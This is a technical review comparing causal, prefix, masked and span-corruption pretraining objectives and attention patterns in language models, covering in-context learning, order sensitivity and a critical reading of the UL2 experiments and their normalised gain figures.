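The theorem therefore shows that one way of doing regression works badly under causal attention, but a causal network might be able to do it another way. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, agree that stacking these layers under a causal mask produces a biased algorithm, and they construct a causal network that avoids the problem. Its early layers transform the inputs to correct for their scale and correlations. A single gradient step on the transformed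 inputs then gives the solution to regularised least squares, which penalises large weights. The approximation improves with every added layer, so a causal network with enough layers can come as close to the right answer as one likes. The remaining question is which algorithm training finds.

### Experiments with both attention patterns

Ding and colleagues first ran their construction on noiseless regression problems with 16 input variables and 40 example pairs. The causal network's squared error on queries stayed above 0.1, while the bidirectional network's error kept falling with depth. Even in the limit of infinite depth, the causal network needed more than 100 pairs to bring the error below 0.01, and it needed even more when the inputs were not centred on zero.

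They then trained ordinary 24-layer softmax transformers on 64,000 sequences. The table shows squared errors for two kinds of regression and error rates for a three-way classification task. The last two columns show results when the example pairs were shuffled during training.

| Task | Bidirectional | Causal | Bidirectional, shuffled | Causal, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.0026 | 0.011 |
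| Non-linear regression | 0.00009 | 0.0029 | 0.000095 | 0.0018 |
| Classification | 27.6% | 32.1% | 26.1% | 26.2% |

The causal models were consistently worse, but the gap in linear regression looks larger as a ratio than in absolute terms. Both models explain more than 99% of the label variance in that task, which is about 5.3. Shuffling nearly closed the gap in classification, which suggests that part of the causal models' disadvantage comes from too little variety in training.

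To test language models, Ding and colleagues pretrained decoder-only versions of T5 with each attention pattern, always using span corruption, and then fine-tuned them on multiple tasks. They also used each pattern to fine-tune three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on a mixture of objectives. All models answered MMLU questions after five worked examples; guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Bidirectional | Causal |
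|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| T5 Large | 32.0% | 26.9% |
| T5 XL | 39.5% | 30.5% |
| PaLM 2 Gecko | 46.6% | 43.3% |
| PaLM 2 Otter | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The T5 comparison isolates the effect of attention well, since the models shared the same objective, data and number of training steps. It provides little evidence about next-token prediction, because none of these T5 models trained on it. The models were also tested after fine-tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues found that causal models did better with zero-shot prompts straight after pretraining. Ding and colleagues report that models pretrained on both prefix and causal language modelling tend to learn better in context with bidirectional attention. They limit this claim in a footnote and do not extend it to models pretrained only causally.

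The largest gap appeared in image captioning. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned PaLI-X, a 55-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, on prompts with four examples. Its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 102.4 with four examples to 92.9 with eight when the decoder used causal attention. The score stayed at about 104 when attention over the examples was bidirectional.

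### Sensitivity to the order of examples

When examples are independent draws from one task, their order carries no information. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that an optimal predictor can then ignore the order. It also proves that averaging a predictor's outputs over all orders never increases its expected error, so sensitivity to order cannot lower expected error in this setting.

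Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, measured this sensitivity on SST-5, a set of film reviews with five sentiment labels, and on 43 of MMLU's 57 subjects. For each question, they drew 10 worked examples, arranged them in 20 random orders and took a majority vote over the answers. Of the questions the vote got right, the last two columns show the share for which at least one order gave a wrong answer.

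| Model | Attention over the prompt | SST-5 accuracy | SST-5, order matters | MMLU, order matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Bidirectional | 48.9% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Bidirectional | 36.4% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | Bidirectional | 55.0% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | Causal | 49.0% | 55.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama2-chat-13B | Causal | 48.3% | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | Causal | 49.4% | 44.9% | 24.7% |
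| Vicuna-13B | Causal | 50.2% | 54.1% | 18.3% |

Xiang and colleagues attribute this large difference to the causal mask. As further evidence, they placed the same example at different positions in the prompt and compared the model's internal representations of it. The similarity between these representations was usually above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL but fell as low as 0.55 in Llama2-chat-7B.

But the two groups differ in much more than attention. The Flan models are encoder-decoder models pretrained on span corruption or the UL2 mixture, then fine-tuned on multiple tasks. The others are decoder-only models pretrained on next-token prediction and fine-tuned mainly for conversation. The groups also differ in training data and position encoding. Moreover, a consistent model isn't necessarily accurate. On SST-5, Flan-T5-XXL was both the most consistent model and the least accurate.

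Causal attention makes order sensitivity possible, but training has a lot of influence on how strong it is. Xiang and colleagues reduced it without changing the mask, by fine-tuning the causal models to represent an example similarly wherever it appears and to give similar outputs when the examples are reordered. For Llama2-chat-7B on SST-5, the share of order-sensitive questions fell from 56.6% to 15.9%, which is within the range of the Flan models, and accuracy rose slightly.

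Bidirectional attention does not remove the dependence on example order either. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token stands, also make the result depend on order. In its tests on regression tasks, transformers that gave every example the same positional encoding performed best when the test data differed from the training data. This may be one reason the Flan models still changed some answers.

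Results from small causal networks are mixed. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a trained causal decoder on classification problems with 20 examples, presenting each problem in 10 different orders. The decoder's predictions hardly changed across orders and stayed close to the ideal ones. In *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025), however, a plain causal decoder predicted random smooth functions substantially worse than a model that treats its context as an unordered set. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a decoder made only of causal attention layers cannot learn to undo a shuffle of its input, because the causal mask stops information from travelling from later tokens to earlier ones, an obstacle that two-way attention removes.

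Fang et al. (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, found that many methods designed to ignore the order of examples perform worse than ordinary causal prompting. They argue that a good method needs two properties: the model should process each example in the context of the others, and it should not have access to an example's answer while processing that example. The 2025 conference version includes prefix attention among the existing methods that compromise on these properties. Full attention does let the model use the other examples as context, so its weakness is presumably that an example can attend to its own label, both directly and through the other examples. Fang et al. propose a method with both properties and report that it outperforms causal prompting and earlier order-independent methods on most of their benchmarks.

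### One predictor, two kinds of context

The analyses so far compare attention patterns, whereas *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares objectives. It treats in-context learning as a function $f(\text{context}, x)$ that predicts the label of a query $x$ from a context of example pairs. Causal and masked training both train this function and differ only in the context they supply for each prediction. To predict the label of pair $j$ out of $N$, causal training supplies pairs $1$ to $j-1$, and masked training supplies all the pairs except $j$.

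Their main theorem concerns a predictor pretrained on $T$ tasks with $N$ examples each and then tested with $k$ examples in the prompt. Its expected error exceeds that of the best available predictor by at most a constant times

$$T^{-1/s} + N^{-1/d} + k^{-1/d} + N^{-1},$$

where $d$ is the combined dimension of an input and its label, and $s$ measures the complexity of the family of tasks. The first term is the cost of having trained on a limited number of tasks. The second and third arise because a finite set of examples describes a task only approximately, in pretraining and in the prompt respectively. The last comes from the reduced contexts used in training. The bound has the same form for both objectives. If the test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks, it gains a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions.

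The theorem also suggests how to divide a fixed budget of $TN$ examples. The best division makes the first two terms shrink at the same rate, so pretraining on a more complex family of tasks should use more tasks with fewer examples each. More pretraining does not reduce the $k$ term, which depends only on the prompt.

Liu and colleagues assume that the examples are independent, the data are bounded, training finds the best predictor in its class, and small changes in the context cause only small changes in the prediction. They prove that transformers without positional encodings meet the last condition. Because they omit those encodings and represent the context as a set, their analysis doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Their result doesn't conflict with Ding and colleagues' because that proof relies on the network processing early examples without access to later ones, and Liu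 and colleagues' analysis has no such restriction.

Equal upper bounds also don't imply equal performance. Causal training supplies about half as many examples per prediction on average, but this barely changes the bound. In a regression with 20 inputs and one label, $d = 21$, and halving the number of examples raises a term of the form $N^{-1/d}$ by only 3%. By the same formula, the $k$ term is only 16% smaller for a prompt with 40 examples than for a prompt with one, although trained networks solve such problems almost perfectly with 40 examples. The theorem gives faster rates when the data lie near a lower-dimensional surface.

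In experiments, Liu and colleagues compared a bidirectional encoder trained to predict masked labels with a GPT-2-style causal transformer. They tested both on linear regression with 20 inputs, the same regression with noisy test labels, random decision trees and small random neural networks. The two models performed almost identically on all four tasks, and on noiseless linear regression both closely matched least squares once the prompt had more than 20 examples.

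For linear regression, the masked model had 6 layers and trained for 200,000 steps, while the causal model had 12 layers and trained for 500,000. However, the masked model processed eight copies of each prompt, each with a different label hidden, whereas a causal model can learn from every label in one pass. The results show that both objectives can produce in-context learning, but not which does so with less compute.

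There are two likely reasons why the causal transformer did so well here after falling behind in Ding and colleagues' tests. First, Liu and colleagues generated new prompts throughout training, about 32 million for the causal regression model, while Ding and colleagues reused 64,000 sequences and found that bidirectional models began to generalise with less data. Second, a gap of a fraction of a percent of the label variance is easy to miss in plotted curves.

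### In-context learning in a masked language model

*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) tests whether a masked model trained on real text can learn from its prompt. It compares Microsoft's 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa with published results for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A masked model does not normally generate text, so Samuel appended a mask to the prompt, had DeBERTa predict the missing token, and repeated this for each new token. DeBERTa's input texts end with a marker, and the model tends to predict a full stop for a mask directly before it, so he placed two extra masks between the predicted token and the marker. He scored each multiple-choice option by masking each of its tokens in turn, along with the two tokens after it.

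The table shows average scores with several worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3's text-completion average is recalculated from its four task scores.

| Task group | DeBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 69.6 | 60.0 |
| Text completion and resolving pronouns | 75.4 | 66.8 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 15.0 | 24.9 |
| Questions without a source text, and common sense | 36.3 | 40.3 |

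With one example, DeBERTa scored 68.4 on SuperGLUE, close to the 68.9 of the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Moving from zero-shot to few-shot prompts raised DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score by 4.2 points and the small GPT-3's by 4.1.

DeBERTa's clearest weakness was factual recall. It answered 17.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 32.1% for GPT-3. Samuel suggests that masked training does less to make a model store facts, because the surrounding text often contains the missing information. The translation gap may simply reflect DeBERTa's training data, which were a small, clean collection of English text.

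The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. DeBERTa used more than three times as much training compute and repeated its much smaller corpus dozens of times, although its loss covered only 15% of the tokens. Most prompts came from the GPT-3 evaluation, which probably favoured GPT-3. Still, these results, like LLaDA's, show that a model can learn in context without next-token training. They also fit the main argument for mixing objectives, because each model was better at something the other did badly.

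### The distance to real mixtures

Regression leaves out much of what makes language difficult. Its examples are independent, so an ideal predictor can ignore their order, but in language the order of words and sentences carries meaning. A language model learning from examples in its prompt has to track the order of words within each example while ignoring the order of the examples. The training task often differs too. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) notes that many studies train a network directly on regression problems, and that it is unclear whether their findings carry over to networks trained to continue sequences.

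Ding and colleagues' limits also assume that the number of layers grows indefinitely, while a real model has a fixed number and also uses them for other computations. It is uncertain how scale affects the advantage of bidirectional attention. In their T5 experiments, the advantage on MMLU grew from 0.8 points in the smallest model to 9 in the largest, but for PaLM 2 it was between 3 and 4 points at every size.

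The largest omission is a controlled test of training on both objectives. Several models in these comparisons, including PaLM 2 and Flan-UL2, were pretrained on mixed objectives, but none had a counterpart trained on a single objective with the same data. Liu and colleagues' framework would allow a first test that needs little compute. Researchers could train one network on both kinds of context (preceding examples and all other examples) and compare it at equal compute with networks trained on only one kind.

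## Controlled comparison of single objectives

A mixture of objectives is worth training only if it beats the best of its component objectives trained alone with the same data and compute. *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (Artetxe, Du and colleagues, 2022) compares several decoder-only models with 6.7 billion parameters, including a hybrid that combined next-token and masked prediction, with bidirectional attention over part of the text. A single-objective model beat the hybrid both after fine-tuning and with zero-shot prompts, but the better objective differed between the two settings. After fine-tuning on six language-understanding tasks, a model trained only on masked prediction averaged 91.0%, the hybrid 90.3%, and a causal model, trained only on next-token prediction, 88.6%. With zero-shot prompts on six other tasks, the causal model averaged 69.0% and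 the hybrid 67.2%.

Released models can't serve as such baselines because they differ in much more than their objective, so researchers have to train their own model on each objective under matched conditions.

### Six pairings at equal compute

Wang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of pretraining objectives to help the research collaboration BigScience choose a design for its planned open model with 176 billion parameters. They used three architectures: a causal decoder, a prefix decoder (one stack with bidirectional attention over the input) and an encoder-decoder. Causal language modelling suits only the causal decoder, prefix language modelling suits the other two, and span corruption works with all three, which makes six pairings. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion, but both used roughly equal compute. Each model was trained on 168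 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text.

Wang and colleagues had every model read 168 billion tokens, so the number of tokens included in the loss varied by objective. The loss covered all 168 billion for the causal model, about 84 billion for the prefix models and about 31 billion for the span-corruption models. They treat covering fewer tokens as a drawback of the objective itself.

Wang and colleagues tested every model with zero-shot prompts from two suites. The EleutherAI suite has about 30 tasks with one prompt each. The T0 suite, named after an earlier model fine-tuned on many prompted tasks, has 11 datasets with several prompts each, and they took the median score over the prompts. Guessing would score 32.9% on the first suite and 41.7% on the second. They then fine-tuned each model on T0's training tasks for 13 billion tokens and tested it again.

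| Architecture | Objective | EleutherAI, pretrained | T0, pretrained | EleutherAI, fine-tuned | T0, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Causal | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.4% | 51.4% |
| Prefix decoder | Prefix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 48.9% | 54.0% |
| Encoder-decoder | Prefix | 39.9% | 41.7% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Causal decoder | Span corruption | – | – | 47.1% | 50.3% |
| Prefix decoder | Span corruption | – | – | 51.0% | 55.2% |
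| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption | – | – | 51.3% | 60.6% |

Immediately after pretraining, the causal decoder scored highest on the EleutherAI suite, with the prefix decoder close behind and the encoder-decoder well below both. Scores on the T0 suite barely distinguish the three models at this stage because all are close to chance. Wang and colleagues left the span-corruption models out of this comparison. Halfway through pretraining, those models had scored between 34.6% and 37.8% on the EleutherAI suite, compared with 39.6% to 42.4% for the other three.

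The halfway scores also allow a rough comparison at equal numbers of loss-bearing tokens. The causal decoder scored 42.4% after training on 84 billion tokens. The finished prefix decoder, trained on about as many loss-bearing tokens, scored 43.5%. Its score was therefore higher for the same number of loss-bearing tokens, but it had used twice the compute. The encoder-decoder with prefix language modelling was behind whether the models were matched on loss-bearing tokens or on compute.

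### The reversal after multitask fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changed the order, and the encoder-decoder trained with span corruption came first on both suites. On the T0 suite, it led the causal decoder by 9.2 points. A version fine-tuned after only 42 billion tokens of pretraining scored 53.7% on the T0 suite, more than the causal decoder scored after pretraining on four times as many tokens.

Architecture alone can't explain the results, because the encoder-decoder trained with prefix language modelling came last on both suites. Span corruption helped only the models that could read the corrupted text in both directions. In the prefix decoder, it beat prefix language modelling by 2.1 points on the EleutherAI suite and 1.2 on the T0 suite, and in the encoder-decoder by 7.1 and 14.8. In the causal decoder, it scored 3.3 and 1.1 points lower than causal language modelling.

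The reversal is also much weaker on the EleutherAI suite, where the best encoder-decoder led the causal decoder by 0.9 points. The T0 suite may exaggerate the effect, since its prompts come from the same project as the fine-tuning data. The EleutherAI suite is also flawed, because three of its tasks were in the fine-tuning set.

Individual tasks account for part of the difference between the suites. The EleutherAI prompts copy those written for GPT-3, so they may have favoured causal models. To check this, Wang and colleagues used EleutherAI prompts throughout and compared the tasks that also appear in the T0 suite with those that don't. Encoder-decoders did relatively well on the shared tasks, while causal decoders did far better on the rest, so the choice of tasks mattered more than the wording. Much of the causal decoders' advantage came from LAMBADA, where the model must predict the missing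 last word of a passage, a task almost identical to their training. In an average over 30 tasks, a 21-point lead on LAMBADA alone would produce an overall lead of 0.7 points, equal to the gap between the causal and prefix decoders after pretraining.

Gaps of that size are also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues trained each pairing only once. They used one corpus and only T5's standard span-corruption setting. All their prompts were zero-shot, so the results don't show which objective makes a model better at learning from examples in its prompt. They later continued training some finished models on another objective but never trained a model on several at once, so the study provides baselines for judging a mixture such as UL2 but no direct evidence about one.

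### The same question with other data

For a comparison at about the same time, Artetxe and colleagues trained models of 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of books, news and web pages. They also matched the number of tokens each model read. All their models were single stacks, so differences in architecture don't affect the comparison.

Artetxe and colleagues trained prefix models only at the two smallest sizes, where their results were close to those of the causal models. In zero-shot accuracy, both objectives averaged 52.3% at 125 million parameters. At 355 million, the causal model averaged 57.7% and the prefix model 57.1%. The larger causal model also had a slightly lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) when predicting the last fifth of a document from the rest, at 15.67 against 15.88, even though the prefix model could read the first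 four fifths bidirectionally, which should have helped it. Artetxe and colleagues attribute this to the prefix model being scored on fewer tokens in training.

Masked prediction with bidirectional attention was the best single objective for fine-tuning at every model size. Its lead over causal training was 0.8 points in the smallest models and 2.4 in the largest.

An experiment by Artetxe and colleagues suggests that span-corruption models score poorly in zero-shot tests partly because of the prompt format. They used MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another. They put the answer word in the middle of the prompt so that a masked model could fill it in, as it does in training. At 2.7 billion parameters, the masked model scored 55.6% without fine-tuning, and a causal model that rated each completed prompt scored 55.1%. At 6.7 billion,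 the causal model was ahead by 1.3 points.

More recent work supports the advantage of masked training for fine-tuned classifiers, with some exceptions. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. They fine-tuned each model with bidirectional attention, using six learning rates and five random seeds per task. Masked training was clearly better for classifying texts and answering questions about a passage. Causal training was as good or better for labelling individual words, such as names. Causal models also led in classification and question answering for about the first 24 billion tokens, and their results depended less on the fine-tuning learning rate.

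*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 2 trillion tokens, using pairs of masked and causal models with the same data and layer sizes. The masked models were better at classification and retrieval, and the causal models were better at generating text. The largest pair had 1 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether this division holds for much larger models.

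### Causal and prefix training since 2025

In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared causal and prefix training again, using almost ten times as much text as Wang and colleagues. They pretrained causal decoders and prefix encoder-decoders at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, on 1.6 trillion tokens of the open RedPajama dataset. The encoder-decoders read the first half of each sequence and predicted the second, so their loss covered 0.8 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned all models on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions, and averaged their scores on 13 benchmarks. Most few-shot prompts contained five examples.

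They matched the models by parameter count, whereas Wang and colleagues had matched them by compute, so the table also includes the 4-billion-parameter decoder, which took about as much compute to train as the 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder.

| Model | Zero-shot, pretrained | Few-shot, pretrained | Zero-shot, fine-tuned | Few-shot, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix encoder-decoder, 8B | 20.0 | 35.1 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
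| Causal decoder, 8B | 31.1 | 43.4 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Causal decoder, 4B | 28.1 | 38.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| Causal decoder, 8B, bidirectional over the input in fine-tuning | – | – | 63.0 | 62.5 |

The 2022 ranking after pretraining held, and it now extends to few-shot prompts. Even the 4-billion-parameter causal decoder beat the largest encoder-decoder, although the two had similar perplexity. But examples did help the encoder-decoder, raising its score by 15 points, compared with 12 for the causal decoder of the same size. Some of that gain may come only from showing the model what kind of answer to give, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their zero-shot prompts were poorly suited to the encoder-decoder.

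After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder scored slightly higher than the causal decoder of equal size and four to five points higher than the causal decoder with equal training compute. The encoder-decoder did not consistently outperform decoders of equal size. At 2 billion parameters, the causal decoder scored 3.7 points higher with zero-shot prompts.

This result agrees with that of Wang and colleagues only about the architecture, though Zhang and colleagues consider the two findings similar. In the 2022 study, the encoder-decoder performed best only with span corruption, and the one trained with prefix language modelling performed worst. The newer models had much more pretraining, and 190,000 steps of fine-tuning instead of 10,000. Either difference could have made up for a weaker objective, but nobody has tested them separately.

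The best fine-tuned model had been pretrained on plain next-token prediction. Zhang and colleagues switched the causal decoder to bidirectional attention over its input only during fine-tuning, which added 4.7 points with zero-shot prompts and 3.5 with few-shot prompts. A developer who wants bidirectional attention in the final model may therefore not need prefix language modelling in pretraining. The evidence is mixed, however. Wang and colleagues saw no meaningful change from the same switch, and in the experiments of Artetxe and colleagues it lowered the largest causal model's average from 88.6% to 80.3%. Artetxe and colleagues' models had only small classification datasets from which to learn the new attention pattern, whereas Zhang and colleagues used FLAN, which is very large. Earlier training with bidirectional attention may also help. Samuel and Charpentier found that models trained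 on both next-token and masked prediction usually gained more than a point from prefix attention at test time, without any prefix training.

Zhang and colleagues trained no prefix decoders, so the large gap they found after pretraining can't be attributed to the objective alone. In the 2022 study, prefix language modelling lowered the score by 0.7 points in a single-stack model, and the encoder-decoder scored another 3.6 points lower.

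Google's Gemma models show a similar change after instruction tuning. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) pretrained encoder-decoders from scratch on 8 trillion tokens with prefix language modelling. After pretraining, their largest model, with 2 billion parameters in each stack, averaged 47.1, while the decoder-only Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters averaged 47.9. After instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder scored 43.9 on a different set of benchmarks and Gemma 2 scored 39.0. The encoder-decoders also scored higher after tuning at all four smaller sizes. They had twice as many parameters as the decoders but used similar compute per answer.

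A result from outside natural language favours causal attention. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a 24-layer model that plans how to synthesise chemical compounds. Bidirectional attention over the prompt made its plans worse for every prompt type tested, and its developers kept the causal mask.

None of these newer comparisons of causal and prefix training included an encoder-decoder trained from scratch on span corruption, which performed best after fine-tuning in the 2022 comparison. The closest evidence comes from converting trained decoders into encoder-decoders. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) reports that continued training on UL2's mixture, which is mostly span corruption, worked better than prefix language modelling for models with up to 1 billion parameters per stack. This held even when the prefix models also learned from a larger model's predictions.

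## Controlled comparison of mixtures: the UL2 experiments

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared single objectives with each other. Tay and colleagues compared single objectives with mixtures that same year, testing every model both after fine-tuning and with a prompt. They concluded that UL2 is the best objective overall and plain causal training the weakest. For these small models, the raw scores support the first conclusion, but less strongly than the published percentages suggest. The second conclusion holds mainly for fine-tuning and for writing tasks.

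### Eleven small models

Tay and colleagues trained six decoder-only models with 167 million parameters and five encoder-decoders with 335 million, which need about as much compute as the smaller decoders. All trained on C4 for 500,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 32 billion tokens by the paper's count. They compared UL2 with three single objectives (causal language modelling, prefix language modelling and T5's span corruption) and two simpler mixtures. One mixture divides training equally between span corruption and causal language modelling. The other combines causal, prefix and masked prediction as UniLM does, except that the model writes out the masked tokens as T5 does.

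The UL2 experiments tested each model on four benchmarks, once after fine-tuning and once with a one-shot prompt, which gives eight scores. One benchmark is SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The other three are writing tasks: summarising news articles (XSum), replying in a dialogue (SGD) and describing the contents of a table (ToTTo). These are scored with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. The ninth measure is the loss on unseen C4 text, where lower is better. The first table shows the loss and the fine-tuned scores.

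| Architecture | Objective | SuperGLUE | XSum | SGD | ToTTo | C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Causal | 62.2 | 28.2 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 2.35 |
| Decoder | Prefix | 62.4 | 28.2 | 55.6 | 59.5 | 2.54 |
| Decoder | Span corruption | 67.7 | 29.1 | 55.5 | 60.5 | 3.62 |
| Decoder | Span corruption + causal | 63.4 | 29.0 | 55.7 | 60.0 | 2.38 |
| Decoder | UL2 | 65.5 | 28.9 | 55.8 | 60.4 | 2.34 |
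| Encoder-decoder | Prefix | 69.3 | 32.0 | 55.7 | 60.9 | 2.42 |
| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption (T5) | 72.0 | 31.1 | 55.8 | 61.3 | 7.23 |
| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption + causal | 72.5 | 31.7 | 55.7 | 60.9 | 2.40 |
| Encoder-decoder | UniLM-style | 71.1 | 31.0 | 55.8 | 61.0 | 2.65 |
| Encoder-decoder | UL2 | 73.1 | 31.9 | 56.1 | 61.5 | 2.55 |

The second table shows the same models with one-shot prompts. The paper has no raw scores for the UniLM-style decoder.

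| Architecture | Objective | SuperGLUE | XSum | SGD | ToTTo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Causal | 39.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Decoder | Prefix | 42.5 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Decoder | Span corruption | 38.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Decoder | Span corruption + causal | 40.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Decoder | UL2 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | Prefix | 38.2 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption (T5) | 38.5 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
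| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption + causal | 39.7 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Encoder-decoder | UniLM-style | 39.9 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Encoder-decoder | UL2 | 41.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

Among the encoder-decoders, UL2 beats every single-objective model on six of the nine measures, and prefix language modelling is slightly ahead on the other three. Among the decoders, UL2 beats every single-objective model on only four. Span corruption alone is better on three of the fine-tuned tasks, and prefix language modelling alone is better on one-shot SuperGLUE and ToTTo.

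But each single objective has a serious weakness that UL2 avoids. A model trained with T5's recipe predicts ordinary text very badly, with a loss of 7.23. The prefix decoder scores five points lower than the span-corruption decoder on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, and it can hardly summarise from a prompt. As intended, UL2 comes close to the best single objective on almost every measure.

The equal mixture of span corruption and causal language modelling is a stronger baseline. As an encoder-decoder, it beats UL2 on one-shot SGD and ToTTo and has a lower loss, while UL2 scores more than twice as high on one-shot XSum. As a decoder, it scores well below UL2 on all three one-shot writing tasks. UL2's additional denoisers therefore seem to help more in a decoder, although Tay and colleagues report only one score per model and don't estimate how much scores vary between runs.

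### Where the 43.6% and 76.1% come from

The paper's best-known results are overall gains of 43.6% over the T5-style encoder-decoder and 76.1% over the GPT-style causal decoder. These aren't averages of the percentage gains, which would be 91% and 590%. Tay and colleagues write only that they normalised the overall score to weight all tasks equally. The following formula reproduces both numbers to within a few tenths of a point:

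$$\text{overall gain} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\frac{g_k}{g_k^{\max}-g_k^{\min}} .$$

Here $g_k$ is UL2's percentage gain over the baseline on measure $k$, and the denominator is the gap between the best and worst of the eleven models on that measure. An overall gain of 76% therefore means UL2's lead over the baseline is, on average, about three quarters of that gap.

This normalisation stops one very large percentage from dominating, but it inflates small differences where all models score similarly. On fine-tuned SGD, where all eleven models are within 1.2% of each other, UL2's rise from 55.8 to 56.1 counts for more than its rise from 7.5 to 11.5 on one-shot XSum. The result also depends on which other models are compared.

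The 76.1% gain also combines the effects of architecture and objective, because it compares an encoder-decoder of 335 million parameters with a decoder of 167 million. An encoder-decoder trained only on prefix language modelling already gains 48.6% over the same baseline, and the UL2 decoder, which is the same size as the causal decoder, gains 45.7%. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang et al. call it "arguably unfair" to double an encoder-decoder's parameters, as Tay et al. and Wang et al. both did; the doubling matches compute but not memory.

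About half of the 45.7% comes from the three one-shot writing tasks, where the causal decoder scored below 1.5. On ToTTo, the UL2 decoder scores 5.80 and the causal decoder 0.20, which counts as a gain of 2,800%, although 5.80 is still a very poor score. The same UL2 decoder scores 60.4 after fine-tuning. On the four fine-tuned tasks, it beats the causal decoder by an average of 2.5%.

One of the baseline scores is probably a misprint. The raw table gives the causal decoder's one-shot XSum score as 1.16, the same as the span-corruption decoder's. But the paper reports the UL2 decoder's score of 8.01 as a gain of 1,190%, which implies a baseline of 0.62. The other models' percentages imply the same baseline, and the table above uses it. The version Tay and colleagues published at ICLR in 2023 also gives 1.16. With that baseline, the gain would be about 590%, but the overall figure of 76.1%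 would hardly change because of the normalisation.

### Objective and attention

All the decoders except the causal one had bidirectional attention over their input. Tay and colleagues report that this was consistently better than fully causal attention, but they give no scores for a UL2 decoder with causal attention. The difference between the causal and UL2 decoders therefore reflects a change in attention as well as objective.

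The prefix decoder helps separate the effect of bidirectional attention from that of span corruption. On one-shot SuperGLUE it scores 42.5, compared with 42.3 for UL2 and 39.2 for the causal decoder, and it is also slightly ahead of UL2 on one-shot ToTTo. On these two tests, a model can match UL2's gain over the causal decoder without span corruption. On one-shot XSum, however, the prefix decoder scores 1.1 and UL2 scores 8.0, so bidirectional attention can't explain UL2's lead.

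On fine-tuned SuperGLUE, the prefix and causal decoders score almost the same (62.4 and 62.2), while UL2 scores 65.5 and span corruption alone scores 67.7. The gain here comes from training the model to restore corrupted text. In the T5 experiments on SQuAD, by contrast, bidirectional attention over the input mattered far more than the objective.

### Long spans and the share of prefix language modelling

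To find out which parts of the mixture matter, Tay and colleagues trained more encoder-decoders with different span lengths and different shares of prefix language modelling. All the mixtures in this table use corruption rates of 15% and 50%.

| Mean span lengths | Prefix share | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned | XSum, fine-tuned | SuperGLUE, one-shot | XSum, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 12 | 0% | 73.7 | 32.0 | 39.3 | 2.6 |
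| 3, 8, 12 | 14% | 71.9 | 32.1 | 38.6 | 4.1 |
| 3, 8, 12, 32 | 11% | 71.0 | 32.2 | 42.7 | 10.6 |
| 3, 8, 12, 32 | 50% | 71.2 | 32.0 | 38.1 | 11.7 |
| 3, 8, 64 | 0% | 70.1 | 32.1 | 38.0 | 7.3 |
| 3, 8, 64 (UL2) | 17% | 70.6 | 31.6 | 41.3 | 11.5 |
| 3, 8, 64 | 50% | 71.3 | 31.6 | 38.1 | 11.8 |
| None | 100% | 69.3 | 31.1 | 38.2 | 6.5 |

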